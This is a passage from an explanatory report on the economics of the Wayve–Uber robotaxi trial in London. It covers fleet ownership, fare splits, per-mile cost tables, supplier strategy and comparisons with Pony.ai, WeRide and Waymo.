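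### Who does what, and who gets paid?

In February 2026, Wayve and Uber set out how they would divide the work. Wayve supplies the software, carmakers supply vehicles suited to driverless use, and Uber provides the app and "will own and operate the fleet", according to *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*, an announcement from Balderton, one of Wayve's investors. It is unclear whether Uber also owns the 15 Mustangs, which Wayve modified itself. Wayve plans to use Nissan cars for a later driverless service, according to The Star.

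Curry (2026) points out in *Uber’s London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* that the companies have not disclosed how they split each fare. Uber normally keeps about 25% and the driver gets the rest. Curry thinks Uber could seek a much higher share when there is no driver to pay. That seems likely, but much of the increase would go on the car, electricity and insurance, which drivers now pay for.

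Wayve raised $1.2 billion in the February funding round, at a valuation of $8.6 billion, from investors including Uber, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis. Uber promised another $300 million, according to CleanTechnica (2026), if the robotaxi rollout reaches certain milestones, which the companies have not disclosed. That would bring the total to $1.5 billion. Uber made an operating profit of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), so the extra $300 million is about 20 days of profit for Uber but matters far more to Wayve.

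The companies plan to offer Wayve's cars in more than ten markets but have given no date. Separately, Uber aims to have robotaxis in at least ten cities by the end of 2026, counting all its suppliers, according to TipRanks' *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*.

Wayve does not depend on robotaxis alone, because it also licenses its software to carmakers. It expects cars with the software to go on sale from 2027. Those cars will steer and respond to traffic while the driver supervises, so carmakers can sell them without waiting for approval of driverless travel.

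### Why does Uber use so many suppliers?

Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020 after costs rose sharply. It now offers rides in other companies' self-driving cars, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta, Motional's in Las Vegas, Avride's in Dallas and WeRide's in Dubai. For London, it has agreements with Wayve and Baidu and plans to add Pony.ai, which it partly owns. 杨 (2026) reports in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that London is one of five European cities in a joint plan for more than 2,000 cars.

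Working with several self-driving companies spreads Uber's risk, since it doesn't have to guess whose software will work best. Uber also has the customers a new robotaxi company needs. If Wayve had its own app with 15 cars, most people who opened it would find none nearby. On Uber, they get an ordinary car when no self-driving one is available.

A company with thousands of cars needs this help much less, and Waymo is already moving away from Uber. Waymo's cars left Uber's app in Phoenix in June, ending a three-year pilot (Popa, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, 2026). In January 2028, Waymo will start taking bookings through its own app in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber now has exclusive rights (Popa, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*, 2026). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called booking through Uber a "crapshoot" (Slashdot, *Waymo Cuts Ties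 With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026). Uber will keep listing Waymo's cars while their agreement lasts (EconoTimes, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*, 2026).

Losing Waymo would leave a large gap in Uber's driverless fleet. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects about 700 fully driverless cars on the app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Bloomberg's September figures put Waymo's fleet in Austin and Atlanta at more than 500 cars, so most of the 700 are probably Waymo's.

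In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) argues that Uber is best off when its partners own the cars. But as Waymo opens more cities alone, Uber becomes more likely to have to finance cars itself, as it has already agreed to do with Wayve. At £60,000 each, 2,000 cars would cost £120 million, which Uber can afford. The bigger change is that Uber would bear the cost of idle cars, which human drivers bear now.

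Having many suppliers protects Uber if one of them fails, but not if one becomes popular enough to attract its own passengers. Waymo plans to use its own app in London from the start. Wayve is less of a threat for now because it sells software, not rides.

### What does a paid mile cost?

Neither company has published its London costs, so the next table combines published figures with assumptions. It assumes that each car runs 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, and drives 40,000 miles a year. If the car carries passengers for 56% of that distance, as Waymo's cars do in California, it drives 22,400 paid miles a year. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

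| Yearly cost per car | With safety driver | Driverless | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and equipment | £12,000 | £12,000 | Assumed £40,000 car and £20,000 conversion, over five years |
| Electricity | £6,000 | £6,000 | 0.5 kWh a mile at 30p per kWh |
| Insurance and repairs | £10,000 | £10,000 | British drivers' average costs, scaled up for longer hours |
| Cleaning, charging staff and parking | £7,000 | £7,000 | Assumed £20 a day |
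| Safety driver | £112,000 | None | Assumed £20 an hour, including employer's costs |
| Remote staff | None | £11,200 | Assumed £20 an hour, with ten cars per worker |
| **Total** | **£147,000** | **£46,200** | |
| **Cost per paid mile** | **£6.56** | **£2.06** | Total divided by 22,400 |

The electricity figures come from *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025), which assumes that electricity costs $0.39 per kWh and that computers and sensors use half the battery, cutting a Chevrolet Bolt's range from 260 miles to 130. The computers and sensors in the London cars may use less.

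Excluding staff who drive or supervise, the car costs about 88p per mile, with or without a paying passenger. That is plausible, because *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026) gives an American estimate of $0.82 (63p) per mile for an ordinary new car, and a robotaxi also needs sensors and frequent cleaning. But the driverless total may be too low. It equals about $10.70 per hour of service, while *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) uses $18 for a simulated fleet of 850 cars. At $18 per hour, a paid mile would cost about £3.46.

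Older cost forecasts were far lower. *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications* (2019) cites an estimate by Chen and Kockelman that the cars, charging equipment and energy would cost $0.42 to $0.49 per occupied mile. That is less than a fifth of the driverless figure in the table.

If passengers paid £3 a mile, each car would bring in £67,200 a year. That fare is at the top of the range in *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026), which found that Uber trips to Los Angeles airport cost $1.92 to $3.90 a mile. With a safety driver, each car would lose about £80,000 a year, or £1.2 million for all 15 cars. Without one, each car would have £21,000 left to cover Wayve's fee, head-office costs and tax.

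The real trial probably loses more per car, because 15 cars spread across London must often drive a long way to pick up passengers. The loss is still tiny compared with the money Wayve has raised, and the trial makes more sense as research spending than as a business.

### Which costs matter most?

The safety driver accounts for about three-quarters of the cost of a supervised ride, so no other saving could make the current service profitable at ordinary fares. In a driverless service, profit depends mainly on how much of the day the cars carry paying passengers and how many cars one remote worker can look after. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

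| Change | Cost per paid mile with safety driver | Cost per paid mile without |
|---|---|---|
| None | £6.56 | £2.06 |
| 40% of miles paid | £9.19 | £2.89 |
| 67% of miles paid | £5.49 | £1.72 |
| 8 hours a day | £7.41 | £2.91 |
| 20 hours a day | £6.39 | £1.89 |
| 3 cars per remote worker | No change | £3.23 |
| 30 cars per remote worker | No change | £1.73 |

If a driverless car ran for only eight hours a day, with only 40% of its miles paid and one remote worker for every three cars, it would cost about £5.71 per paid mile, nearly as much as the supervised car in the first row.

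Remote staffing affects costs most when each worker has only a few cars. Going from three cars per worker to ten saves £1.17 a mile, but going from ten to 30 saves only another 33p. With more cars per worker, there are also fewer people to help when many cars stop at once, as happened in San Francisco during its power cut. An operator that removes the driver may still have to pay someone to ride in the car. Operators of self-driving shuttles often keep an attendant on board and employ remote staff as well, according to *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems*.

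Long hours help because they spread the cost of the car over more passengers, but few people want a ride at 4am. A car with a range of 130 miles that drives about 114 miles a day would also need to charge almost daily, and it would usually drive to the charger without a passenger. The operator has to decide whether an empty car should wait, move towards likely customers or go back to charge, and a wrong choice adds empty miles. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) argues that the right choice depends on how full the car's battery is.

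Cheaper sensors would save less than one might expect from Wayve's marketing. If equipping the car cost $2,000 instead of £20,000, each paid mile would cost about 16p less. Raising the share of miles that are paid from 56% to 67% would save more than twice as much.

### Is a robotaxi cheaper than a human driver?

On a fare of £3 a mile, Uber would normally keep 75p and pay the driver £2.25, from which the driver would cover the car's costs. The driverless car costs £2.06 a mile, so Uber would save only 19p a mile, or about £4,200 per car per year, and would have to pay Wayve out of that. If Uber already keeps 29% of the fare, as the Oxford researchers found in Britain, the saving falls to about 7p a mile.

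The saving is small because human drivers earn so little after costs, and because Uber doesn't pay them to wait. If a robotaxi had paying passengers for 67% of its miles, the saving would rise from £4,200 to about £14,100 a year, which could be enough to pay Wayve a reasonable fee.

*Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. A platform should not use self-driving cars if running one costs more than the platform expects to pay a driver. In one of the paper's examples, the platform was sometimes better off without self-driving cars even when they cost less than drivers. The model is simplified, with every destination the same distance away, but it explains why Uber might want human drivers for years after driverless cars become legal.

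Szumski reports that Uber is short of drivers in some countries, partly because of high fuel prices, and might have to adopt robotaxis before they are cheap enough. London has no shortage of drivers, so Uber has less reason to hurry there.

These figures also help explain why Wayve wants to sell to carmakers. If Wayve received the whole £4,200 saving, it would need the equivalent of about 220,000 robotaxis running for a year to bring in $1.2 billion. Carmakers sell millions of cars, so even a small fee on each could bring in more.

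### Do other robotaxi companies make money?

Pony.ai has the most encouraging published figures. In November 2025, it announced in *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) that its newest cars were breaking even in Guangzhou. Each car completed 23 orders a day and brought in about 299 yuan in net revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That is about $42 a day, or $1.80 an order.

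The claim was based on two weeks of results just after launch, when curiosity may have raised demand. Pony.ai has since reached the same point in Shenzhen, but its calculation leaves out head-office research and the cost of opening in new cities, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). London's costs are also much higher. The driverless car in the table would cost about £132 a day, four times what a Guangzhou car brought in, though London passengers would pay far more per trip.

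Pony.ai as a whole is still far from profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a gross profit of $7.9 million and spent $76.6 million on research, sales and administration, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). Its net loss was $136 million, but $77 million of that came from a fall in the value of investments rather than from its operations. A car that only breaks even does nothing to cover those operating expenses. If each car made a surplus of $20 a day, Pony.ai would need about 42,000 cars to cover them, and it had 2,768 at the end of September.

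Insuring one of Pony.ai's newest cars now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Wayve might get a similar discount, but insurers would probably want to see a driverless safety record first.

WeRide is also growing quickly and losing money, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Alphabet does not publish separate profits for Waymo, the largest American service, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo covers its costs even in San Francisco.

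### Would driverless rides be cheaper?

The London trial can't show whether the service can make money, because Wayve and Uber charge the ordinary fare. A supervised ride costs an estimated £6.56 a mile, more than twice the assumed fare, so the companies are covering the difference.

Fares elsewhere do not give a clear answer either. The price-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average in spring 2025, compared with about $16 for an Uber and $14 for a Lyft. Passengers were willing to pay more for a car without a driver, at least while it was new. Iamo's low fares in the Furttal are no better a guide, because a service with so few cars and passengers is very unlikely to cover its costs.

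If driverless cars do become cheaper to run than human-driven ones, how much of the saving reaches passengers will depend on competition. With Waymo, Freenow and Uber all offering them in London, fares would probably fall. If only one company had a large fleet, it could charge the ordinary fare and keep the difference.

Uber can still use the trial to measure how many passengers turn down a Wayve car when an ordinary one costs about the same. If many do, Uber may have to charge less for a robotaxi, and on these estimates it has very little room to do so.
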